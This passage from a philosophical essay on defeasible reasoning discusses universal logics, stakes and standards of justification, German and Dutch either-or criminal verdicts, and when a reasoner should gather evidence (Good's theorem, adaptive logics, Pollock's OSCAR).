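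The reply runs into trouble if the universal logic is deductive. Prakken discusses systems in which every argument is deductively valid and people can attack only its premises. Suppose a village has 500 men, of whom 100 have beards, and 500 women, none of whom do. Men there usually have no beard, but a deductive system needs a premise such as "if this person is a man, he has no beard", which we treat as uncertain. If we then meet someone with a beard, we can infer by modus tollens that this person is not a man, yet everyone in the village with a beard is a man. Prakken points out that we can easily commit such fallacies if we reduce defeasible reasoning to deduction from uncertain premises. A defeasible rule that lets us infer "no beard" from "man" need not let us infer "not a man" from "beard".

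So the universal logic needs at least one defeasible rule. Pollock's general rule about statistics would cover the beard example, with "most men have no beard" as a premise. But that rule has its own kind of defeater, information about narrower classes, which does not apply to promises or witnesses. If we add a rule for each kind of reason, the logic is universal only because it lists rules for different fields, and Toulmin could accept most of that.

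In *A normative account of defeasible and probabilistic inference*, Lemos (2014) defends a simpler version, in which a reasoner has some knowledge of a subject and rules about when to draw conclusions, such as "if a reliable expert says so, believe it". The knowledge and rules can change, while the logic that applies them stays the same.

Lemos uses an example of 100 swans in a dark room to show how much depends on the subject. Two experts are asked to guess the swans' colours, and both know that 99 swans in 100 are white. The first uses classical logic and declines to guess. The second reasons defeasibly and could say that all the swans are white. If each mistake cancels one correct answer, the second expert scores 98 and the first scores 0. But if 99 swans in 100 are instead black and the experts don't know it, the second expert's guess scores −98.

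Lemos concludes that success depends on both the logic and the subject. But the second expert used the same logic in both rooms, so the logic can't explain why the guess was good in one and terrible in the other. We can keep a single logic by putting everything else into the knowledge and the rules, but then we learn very little from the logic about which inferences are worth making.

### When more is at stake

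Facts about swans and elements could at least be premises, but it is less clear how to treat the consequences of being wrong. Horty considers this in a second version of his yacht example, where the deposit is only one dollar. Many people would then say that the buyer should pay it, although the letters from his brother and sister have not changed.

With some invented numbers, we can see why. Let p be the probability that the buyer inherits the money, G what he gains if he gets the yacht, and D the deposit. Paying is worthwhile on average if p × G > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as

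p > D / (D + G).

Suppose a buyer will gain $50,000 if he inherits and lose his deposit if he doesn't. If the deposit is $100,000, he should pay it only if his chance of inheriting is more than two-thirds. If the deposit is one dollar, a chance of 1 in 50,000 is enough. So if he thinks he has a 64% chance of inheriting, he should pay the small deposit but not the large one.

This is not good evidence that the stakes affect what he should believe. He should take the chance for a dollar even if he is nearly certain that he will inherit nothing, just as it can be sensible to buy a lottery ticket that will almost certainly lose. A better example is a cook who remembers that a sauce contains no nuts. For an ordinary dinner, she treats this as settled. If a guest could die from eating nuts, she should not, although her memory is just as good.

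As Horty pointed out, if stakes matter in this way, a nonmonotonic logic would have to grade statements by how firmly the premises support them. Floating conclusions might then count as supported, but less firmly than conclusions that have the same argument in every extension.

Prakken suggests that competing definitions of "justified" may capture different strengths of justification, each useful in some contexts. We can rank four of the standards from earlier examples, with the strictest at the top. If at least one stable extension exists, anything that meets one standard also meets those below it.

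| Standard | Example that meets it but nothing stricter |
|---|---|
| An argument for it is in the grounded extension | Tweety flies, if we know only that it is a bird |
| The same argument for it is in every stable extension | Cody can't escape by flying |
| Every stable extension supports it, by different arguments | Rykkje likes ice skating |
| At least one stable extension supports it | Nixon was a pacifist |

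As Prakken notes, criminal cases require a higher standard of proof than civil ones, and mathematicians accept only deductive arguments. The lowest standard may be enough for choosing between two equally good actions, as in Pollock's picnic site example, but not for choosing which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

This grading has a serious weakness as a guide to how much to risk, because it depends only on which arguments defeat which. When two witnesses agreed that the suspect was guilty but disagreed about the weapon, their shared conclusion met the third standard whether the probability of guilt was 96% or 64%, a difference that would matter to a jury.

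The cook's case also shows a limit to the idea that everything relevant can be added as a premise. We can add the premise that a guest could die from eating nuts, but it is not evidence about what is in the sauce. It supports a conclusion about whether to rely on the cook's memory, so a universal logic would have to cover when to accept a statement as well as whether it is true.

### Theft or receiving

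Courts don't leave it to each judge to decide which inferences are acceptable. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a man caught with stolen jewellery who is either a thief or a buyer of stolen goods. They argue that whether he can be punished depends on the legal system. Their source for the law was a personal communication from 2007. Published legal sources confirm that German and Dutch courts treat the problem differently, although both rules are more complicated than the example suggests.

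In BVerfG (2019), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two men whom a lower court had convicted of "theft or receiving". Police had found many stolen goods on their premises, but the lower court couldn't establish whether the men had stolen them or acquired them from others. It sentenced them to six and four years. A German court in this position names both crimes in the verdict and imposes the mildest penalty that either would allow. Schuster and colleagues are wrong to say that it picks the lesser crime. Here the minimum sentence for theft was lower, so the court used the penalties for theft. It also assumed the smaller amount of damage that receiving would have caused.

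German judges may do this only if they have exhausted the evidence and are certain that the defendant committed one of the two crimes. They must also have ruled out every innocent explanation. They therefore could not convict the man with the jewellery if he might have bought it without knowing it was stolen.

This condition supplies the premise that Horty found missing in arguments for floating conclusions, that one of the extensions must be right. Once a judge knows that the man is either a thief or a receiver, it follows deductively that he is a criminal. The judge could not conclude this merely because one witness reports a theft and another a purchase, since both might be wrong. The Constitutional Court also held that, in each version of the events, the defendant must have done everything that the definition of one of the crimes requires, so it isn't enough to be convinced of some wrongdoing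 that the two crimes have in common.

The inference "He committed A or B, and both are crimes, so he is a criminal" is equally valid for any two crimes, but German judges can convict someone of "A or B" only if the crimes are also similar in how people judge them morally and in the offender's attitude to what he did. This further condition has nothing to do with evidence, and it has changed over time. According to a German decision published by HRRS, the courts refused to convict anyone of "theft or receiving" until 1934, when they began to allow it on the grounds that people disapprove of the receiver as much as of the thief.

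Dutch judges have to choose which of two offences a defendant committed. In *Of/Of* ("Either/Or"), Altena-Davidsen describes a man who had taken nearly 30,000 euros from the supermarket chain he worked for. He had either kept bags of money that he was supposed to deposit, which is embezzlement, or taken bags out of the safe after others had deposited them, which is theft. A lower court did not decide which. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that it should have, even though the maximum prison sentence was the same for both offences.

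In practice, the rule is less strict than Schuster and colleagues suggest. A judge may convict a defendant of theft if there is enough evidence for it, even when other possibilities remain. Altena-Davidsen found only one published case that ended in an acquittal because the judges could not choose.

Dutch judges don't have to choose between details that make no difference to the crime. If a defendant hit the victim with either a baseball bat or a tennis racket, the verdict can usually leave open which it was, provided there is enough evidence for both. This has the same form as the money case, where two incompatible accounts lead to a shared conclusion. But the law treats theft and embezzlement as separate crimes, while it doesn't distinguish between hitting someone with a bat and with a racket. Altena-Davidsen therefore suggests that lawmakers could reduce the problem by simplifying the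 list of property crimes.

When she wrote, a draft of a new Dutch code of criminal procedure would have allowed either-or verdicts too. She grants that one can see such a verdict as logically the most correct, but she is reluctant to allow it. She thinks the state should have to establish what happened and exactly what it blames the defendant for, and that the police might investigate less thoroughly if they didn't need to find out. A Dutch and a German judge could thus agree that a man must be either a thief or a receiver, and about everything that follows from this, but only the German judge could convict him on that basis.

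## When should a reasoner gather evidence instead of concluding?

A judge has heard John say that the suspect stabbed the victim and Bob say that the suspect shot the victim. Whether it is safe to conclude that the suspect killed the victim depends on whether one cause could have misled both witnesses, which the judge doesn't yet know. Prakken observes that a judge in this position would ask the witnesses "did you hear any sound?" before drawing a conclusion. He thinks we can account for this if we treat defeasible patterns as principles of acceptance, because we can then also consider what a reasoner should do next. He refers to Schlechta's unpublished notes on this point.

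A gunshot is loud and a stabbing is not, so the answers may show which witness is wrong about the weapon. That alone would not help much with the verdict, because if we were sure that at least one of the two had seen the killing, the suspect would be guilty whichever weapon it was. But the question also tests whether the witnesses saw anything at all. If Bob says he stood a few metres away when the suspect fired but heard nothing, the judge has reason to doubt that Bob was there.

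A consequence relation does not by itself give anyone a reason to gather more evidence. "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies" whether or not we could easily learn more about Tweety. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a similar problem about probability. If the probability of a hypothesis is a logical relation between the hypothesis and some evidence, then its probability on a little evidence is as correct as its probability on a lot, and it is unclear why anyone should bother to collect more.

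### Changing one's mind without new information

We may withdraw a conclusion because we learn something new, as when we hear that Tweety is a penguin, or because we think further about what we already knew. *A General Characterization of Adaptive Logics* (Batens 2001) calls the first the external dynamics of reasoning and the second the internal dynamics. Pollock called these "synchronic" and "diachronic", but he swapped the meanings of the two words between papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars have concentrated on the external dynamics.

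Batens designed his adaptive logics to model both. In one kind, for reasoning from inconsistent information, each line of a proof carries a condition, such as that the premises don't contradict themselves about a certain statement. If a later line shows that the condition fails, we mark the earlier line and stop relying on it. Batens (2002), in *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs*, gives an example in symbols, which we could put into words as follows. An investigator's file on a burglary contains five statements:

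1. The front door was locked, the back door was locked, and the alarm sounded.
2. Either the front door was not locked or the burglar had a key to it.
3. Either the back door was not locked or the burglar had a key to it.
4. At least one of the doors was not locked.
5. If the alarm sounded, the front door was not locked.

The file contradicts itself. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but the investigator still wants to draw sensible conclusions from the file. The table shows how those conclusions change as the investigator works through the file.

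| What the investigator has noticed | Key to the front door? | Key to the back door? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements 1, 2 and 3 imply that the burglar had both keys, if the file is consistent about each door | yes | yes |
| By 1 and 4, the file is inconsistent about at least one door | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| By 1 and 5, the file is inconsistent about the front door | withdrawn | yes |

Once the investigator knows that the file contradicts itself about the front door, statement 4 is no longer a reason to distrust what the file contains about the back door. The conclusion about the back-door key therefore returns, even though nobody has added anything to the file.

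Batens argues that people can't generally avoid such reversals, because many kinds of inference have no positive test. A positive test is a procedure that shows, after finitely many steps, that a conclusion follows from the premises whenever it does. Deductive logic has one, since we can list all possible proofs in order and will eventually reach a proof of the conclusion if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and in a language rich enough to talk about "all" and "some", there is no general way to find out that it will never end. Defeasible conclusions depend on the absence of such proofs. We may conclude that Tweety flies only if nothing we know implies that Tweety doesn't. Batens thinks the only sensible approach is to presume that there is no such implication until we find one.

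### Justified now, warranted in the end

In Pollock's theory of belief, further reasoning can defeat a belief that is justified now, even without any new information. He calls a belief warranted if it would be undefeated after the person had done all the reasoning they could from the information they already have. In the burglary example, the belief that the burglar had a key to the front door is justified at first but never warranted.

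Defeasible reasoning aims at warranted conclusions, but nobody can wait until they have identified them, as Pollock explained in 2008. Suppose a program concludes P by default. If logic alone implied not-P, then P would be defeated. A program that waited to rule this out might wait forever, since there is no general method for establishing that a sentence has no proof. Most programs for defeasible reasoning avoided the problem by using languages simple enough that a program could always settle such questions, but these languages are too simple for much of what people want to reason about.

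*Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes Pollock's own solution, a program called OSCAR that models a rational agent. It draws conclusions provisionally and takes them back when it finds a defeater. Pollock showed that, if OSCAR's rules are well behaved, then for each warranted statement there is a stage after which OSCAR always accepts it, and for each unwarranted statement there is a stage after which OSCAR never does.

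In the simplest case, only a proof of not-P could defeat P. OSCAR accepts P immediately and starts looking for that proof. If one exists, OSCAR eventually finds it and permanently gives up P. If not, OSCAR continues to accept P. Either way, it ends up with the right answer after revising its conclusion at most once. But until it finds a proof, it cannot tell whether none exists or it hasn't searched long enough.

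An agent has to act before it knows whether more reasoning would change its beliefs, so Pollock has OSCAR act on the beliefs that are justified at the time. Occasionally it will do something that it would not have done after more thought, but Pollock doesn't regard this as irrational. People make mistakes because they haven't observed something relevant or haven't had time to think of it, and no design could eliminate either kind of mistake.

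From this we know which beliefs to use when we act, but not when to stop thinking. Batens leaves that to "pragmatic considerations", by which we decide at each stage whether to continue the proof or rely on what we have. When there is a conclusive check, he thinks a sensible person will normally use it. But he adds in a 2001 footnote that we might skip it if carrying it out would be far worse than making a mistake.

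Batens defends relying on an unfinished proof because it gives an estimate of the final result that may improve and never gets worse. That seems right about our overall grasp of the premises but is wrong about particular conclusions. If the investigator had stopped after drawing the first conclusions, the one about the back-door key would have been correct, but stopping one step later, after more careful work, would have meant losing it. Horsten and Welch (2007) object more generally, proving that the final consequences of an adaptive logic can be much more complex than those of ordinary propositional logics. They conclude that unfinished proofs may not approximate these consequences in the way Batens claims, and they also doubt that people reason like this about inconsistent theories. However, their results allow for infinitely many premises, and for a short file like the investigator's,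 Batens has a procedure that always stops with the right answer.

### A debate with a time limit

If we can't complete all the relevant reasoning, it matters how we use the time we have. Loui (1992), in *Process and Policy*, proposes that people treat rules that can conflict as policies they bring to deliberation. "Believe what witnesses say" is then a policy about where to start, so a lying witness doesn't refute it. Loui thinks people construct rational beliefs through disputation, and that how they do so matters. He thinks the success of mathematical logic has given people a mistaken picture in which the premises fix what we may believe and reasoning merely uncovers it.

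His preferred process is a debate. The prosecutor argues that the suspect killed the victim, since both witnesses said so. The defence looks for an objection and finds that the witnesses contradict each other about the weapon. The prosecutor looks for an answer and finds that they stood at opposite ends of the street, so the same thing is unlikely to have misled both. When time runs out, the court decides by the arguments that remain undefeated. This search is efficient because each side looks only for something that would change the current result. Someone who listed the consequences of the case file would spend most of their time on facts that nobody disputes.

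A drawback is that the result depends on how long the debate lasts and who speaks when. Two courts could start from the same file, follow the same rules and reach different verdicts because one of them debated for another hour. If beliefs are something we construct, this doesn't show that either court reasoned badly, but a procedure can still be poor. If the prosecutor always had the last word, courts would accept too many accusations. We would learn this from a series of cases, much as we learn how reliable a heuristic is.

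A debate can also show what evidence to look for. Gordon's *The Pleadings Game* models a dialogue in which two players try to identify the issues between them, not to decide them. The players may dispute whether a defeasible rule is valid and which of two rules takes priority, but not the rules of the game. In our example, both sides would agree that John and Bob made their statements and that the statements conflict. They would disagree about whether either man had a clear view, so the court should investigate that.

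The philosopher Douglas Walton made this guidance more specific by listing critical questions for each common type of argument. For witness testimony, we can ask whether it is consistent with itself, with the known facts and with what other witnesses say, whether the witness is biased, and how plausible the story is in the first place. As with the six questions about experts, an unfavourable answer can defeat the argument. An unanswered question also identifies missing information. The judge who asks about a sound is checking the testimony against other facts.

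The effect of an unanswered question on the argument is less clear. If we could suspend an argument just by asking whether the witness was biased, anyone could block any testimony. If no question could suspend an argument, a party could rely on an expert and refuse to say what evidence the expert had. Walton therefore held that someone who relies on an expert has to be able to show, if asked, that the opinion rests on evidence, while someone who suggests that the expert is untrustworthy has to give some reason to think so.

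### What is a question worth?

Walton's lists contain more questions than anyone has time to ask, so we need a way to choose among them. Horty compared the value of drawing a conclusion with the harm of being wrong. That comparison helps a judge choose between concluding and not concluding, but the judge can also ask a question first, and we can assign a value to asking it.

Suppose the probability that the suspect is guilty is 0.64, as it was when the two witnesses might both have been wrong for the same reason. Let a wrong conviction have a loss of 10 and a wrong acquittal a loss of 1. Convicting now has an expected loss of 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, and acquitting now has an expected loss of 0.64 × 1 = 0.64, so the judge should acquit. With these losses, convicting is better only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

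Now suppose the judge can ask a question whose answer indicates the right verdict 95% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The table gives the probability of each combination of truth and answer, and how much each verdict would add to the expected cost.

| | The answer indicates guilt | The answer indicates innocence |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect is guilty | 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.608 | 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032 |
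| The suspect is innocent | 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018 | 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.342 |
| Cost of convicting | 0.018 × 10 = 0.18 | 0.342 × 10 = 3.42 |
| Cost of acquitting | 0.608 × 1 = 0.608 | 0.032 × 1 = 0.032 |

The judge should convict if the answer indicates guilt and acquit if it indicates innocence. The expected loss is then 0.18 + 0.032 = 0.212, down from 0.64. The question is worth asking if the loss from asking it is less than 0.428, a little under half the loss from a wrong acquittal.

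All of this benefit comes from answers that indicate guilt, because only they change the judge's decision. If the answer indicates innocence, the judge acquits, as he or she would have without asking. A question has no value in this sense if no answer to it would change the decision. Suppose the answer is correct only 80% of the time. An answer that indicates guilt would raise the probability of guilt from 64% to 88%, which is a lot of information, but the judge would still acquit. In this case, an answer has to be correct more than about 85% of the time to have any value.

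The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about such cases in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states it as the theorem that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence instead of ignoring it. Torsell also reports that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. The idea behind the proof is that a judge who planned to acquit can still acquit after hearing the answer, and so can expect to do at least as well as before. If some answer would make a different verdict better, the judge can expect to do better. This gives a reply to Ayer, since the probability on a little evidence may be perfectly correct, but we expect to make better decisions with more.

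The theorem assumes that the agent has exact probabilities, updates them in the standard way and chooses whatever has the best expected result. It also assumes that asking takes no time, money or effort and does not affect the facts at issue. A judge's questions often violate these last two assumptions, since they cause delay and may alert a witness who is lying.

The assumption about exact probabilities is also doubtful. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Suppose, for example, that someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that has already landed. You win $12 if it landed heads and lose $10 otherwise, so the bet is worth $1 on average. There is also an unrelated claim you know nothing about, so for you its probability could be anything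 from 0 to 1. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether the claim is true offers to tell you whether "the coin landed heads" and the claim are either both true or both false. If the friend says yes, the coin landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so for you the probability of heads could now also be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the friend says no. If you judge bets by the worst probability you can't exclude, you will now refuse a bet you were happy to take, whatever your friend says, so you would have done better not to listen. Bradley and Steele note that their result depends on how we think people should plan a series of decisions. If you could commit in advance to taking the bet, the information would do you no harm.

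The judge is probably in this position too, because few people could honestly say that the probability of guilt is 0.64 and not 0.55 or 0.7. The calculation is still useful. The question is worth about 0.30 if the probability is 0.55 and about 0.52 if it is 0.7, so a judge who loses 0.1 by asking it should ask in either case.

Good's theorem also doesn't apply to thinking, because it is about agents who already know what their information implies. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, raised this difficulty. A person who bets on a distant digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. We could treat the calculation as a kind of question and estimate its value, but making the estimate also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to make it.

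Loui, in *Defeasible Decisions*, suggests stopping this regress by treating the analysis of a decision as defeasible reasoning too. An argument for an action may rest on a rough calculation, and an argument that takes more into account can defeat it. The comparison between 3.6 and 0.64 was an argument for acquitting now, and the longer calculation, which included the option of asking, defeated it. We could also include the delay or the chance that the witness will lie, but until somebody produces such an argument, we may act on the one we have. Loui says that this does not allow us to ignore decisions about how to decide, but we need not settle all of them before acting.

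### Does accepting an answer close the question?

If the two witnesses could only have made independent mistakes, the probability of guilt was 96%. A rule that accepts whatever is more than 95% probable lets the judge accept that the suspect is guilty. Convicting now has an expected loss of 0.36. If the judge asks the question first, and acquits if the answer indicates innocence, the expected loss falls to 0.07. The question is therefore worth asking if asking it adds no more than 0.29 to the expected loss, even though the judge could already accept guilt.

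The philosopher Jane Friedman has argued that we should not inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. On her view, people who are trying to find something out have suspended judgment about it. Something seems wrong with a detective who says, "I believe the butler did it, and I'm wondering who did it." If Friedman is right, a judge who accepts that a suspect is guilty should stop asking who did it.

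Her critics appeal to cases of double-checking. Someone leaving for a month may believe, and even know, that the oven is off, but still go back to look. Elise Woodard argues that this can be rational. Arianna Falbo similarly holds that people who already know an answer can inquire to improve on what they have, for instance by becoming more certain or understanding the answer better.

A defender of Friedman could say that the traveller stops believing that the oven is off while checking it. This is hard to defend if belief depends on what our evidence supports, because the evidence hasn't changed. It is easier to defend if we replace belief with acceptance in Kyburg's sense, which holds only for a range of circumstances. The traveller accepts that the oven is off when planning dinner but not when leaving the house empty for a month. Similarly, the judge could accept that the suspect is guilty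 when deciding which lead the police should follow next, but treat it as an open question for the verdict. Accepting a statement then closes a question only for certain purposes, and one way to identify those purposes is to consider whether asking again would be worthwhile.

Friedman has also argued that the norms of inquiry conflict with the more familiar principle that we are always permitted to believe what our evidence strongly supports. Suppose you stand outside a busy station in New York, counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. You have excellent evidence about the people walking past, the traffic and the weather, so you are permitted to draw many conclusions about them. But drawing them would make you lose count, so to answer your question you must leave most of them undrawn. Some philosophers, such as David Thorstad, reply that norms of inquiry are practical norms about what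 to do, and so can't conflict with norms about what to believe.

The window case matters for defeasible reasoning whichever side is right. Default logics are designed to determine which conclusions are available to a reasoner, and we can use one without settling which conclusions are worth drawing. In a debate with a time limit, the choice of which conclusions to draw greatly affects the result.

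### Can a logic describe inquiry?

Logicians have built precise theories of reasoning that changes over time, and a pattern in such a theory can be valid or invalid. So the fact that reasoning changes may not favour the heuristic view, though Prakken's remark about the judge suggests that it does.

Batens's adaptive logics are one example. At each stage of a proof, a definition determines which lines we may rely on, and he stresses that the person using the logic does not get to choose. An investigator who still relied on the front-door key after noticing that the file contradicts itself about the front door would be making a mistake. The logics also define precisely which conclusions are final, meaning that no further reasoning could overturn them.

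Other logicians include questions and answers in the logic. Van Benthem (2008), in *Logical dynamics meets logical pluralism?*, holds that inference is just one way of producing information, and that logic should give the other ways at least equal standing. His example is a waiter who brings a beer, a wine and a water to three people. The waiter asks who has the wine, then who has the beer, and then puts down the water without asking. There are six ways to match the drinks with the people at the start, two after the first answer, and one after the second. A third question would add no information, so the waiter infers who has the water.

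Logics of this kind have laws about what people know after an announcement. For example, if someone truthfully announces that it is raining, and everybody hears and trusts the announcement, then everybody knows that it is raining. But people don't always come to know what someone truthfully announces. If I tell you, "It is raining and you don't know it," this may be true before I say it, but afterward you know that it is raining, so the statement is false and you can't know it. This single counterexample is enough to make the general claim invalid, just as in deductive logic, even though the claim is about a process that takes place over time.

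So reasoning can be dynamic without being heuristic. Good's theorem also supports this point. For agents who meet the theorem's conditions, "Don't turn down free evidence" holds without exception, unlike a rule of thumb.

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity* (Schwartz, 2014) models a reasoner as a system that adds one statement at a time to a list. Each statement has a label that records when the system added it, which earlier statements it came from, which later ones depend on it, how firmly the system holds it, and whether the system still believes it. If a contradiction turns up, the system uses the labels to find the statements responsible and stops believing at least one of them.

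Schwartz divides the system into a logic and what he calls a controller. The logic can be ordinary predicate calculus, in which no inference becomes invalid. The controller determines which inferences to make, what to do with new information, and which statement to give up. He describes logics as generic and controllers as specific to an application. Israel demanded a similar separation when he accused the early researchers of confusing logic with forming beliefs.

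Schwartz requires a proof that the controller is correct, meaning that it derives everything important and keeps the beliefs consistent. A controller can therefore meet an exact standard too, but somebody has to decide what counts as important for the system's purpose. In a murder trial, a controller would be bad if it derived the time of sunset but never compared it with the witnesses' statements, even if every inference it made was valid.
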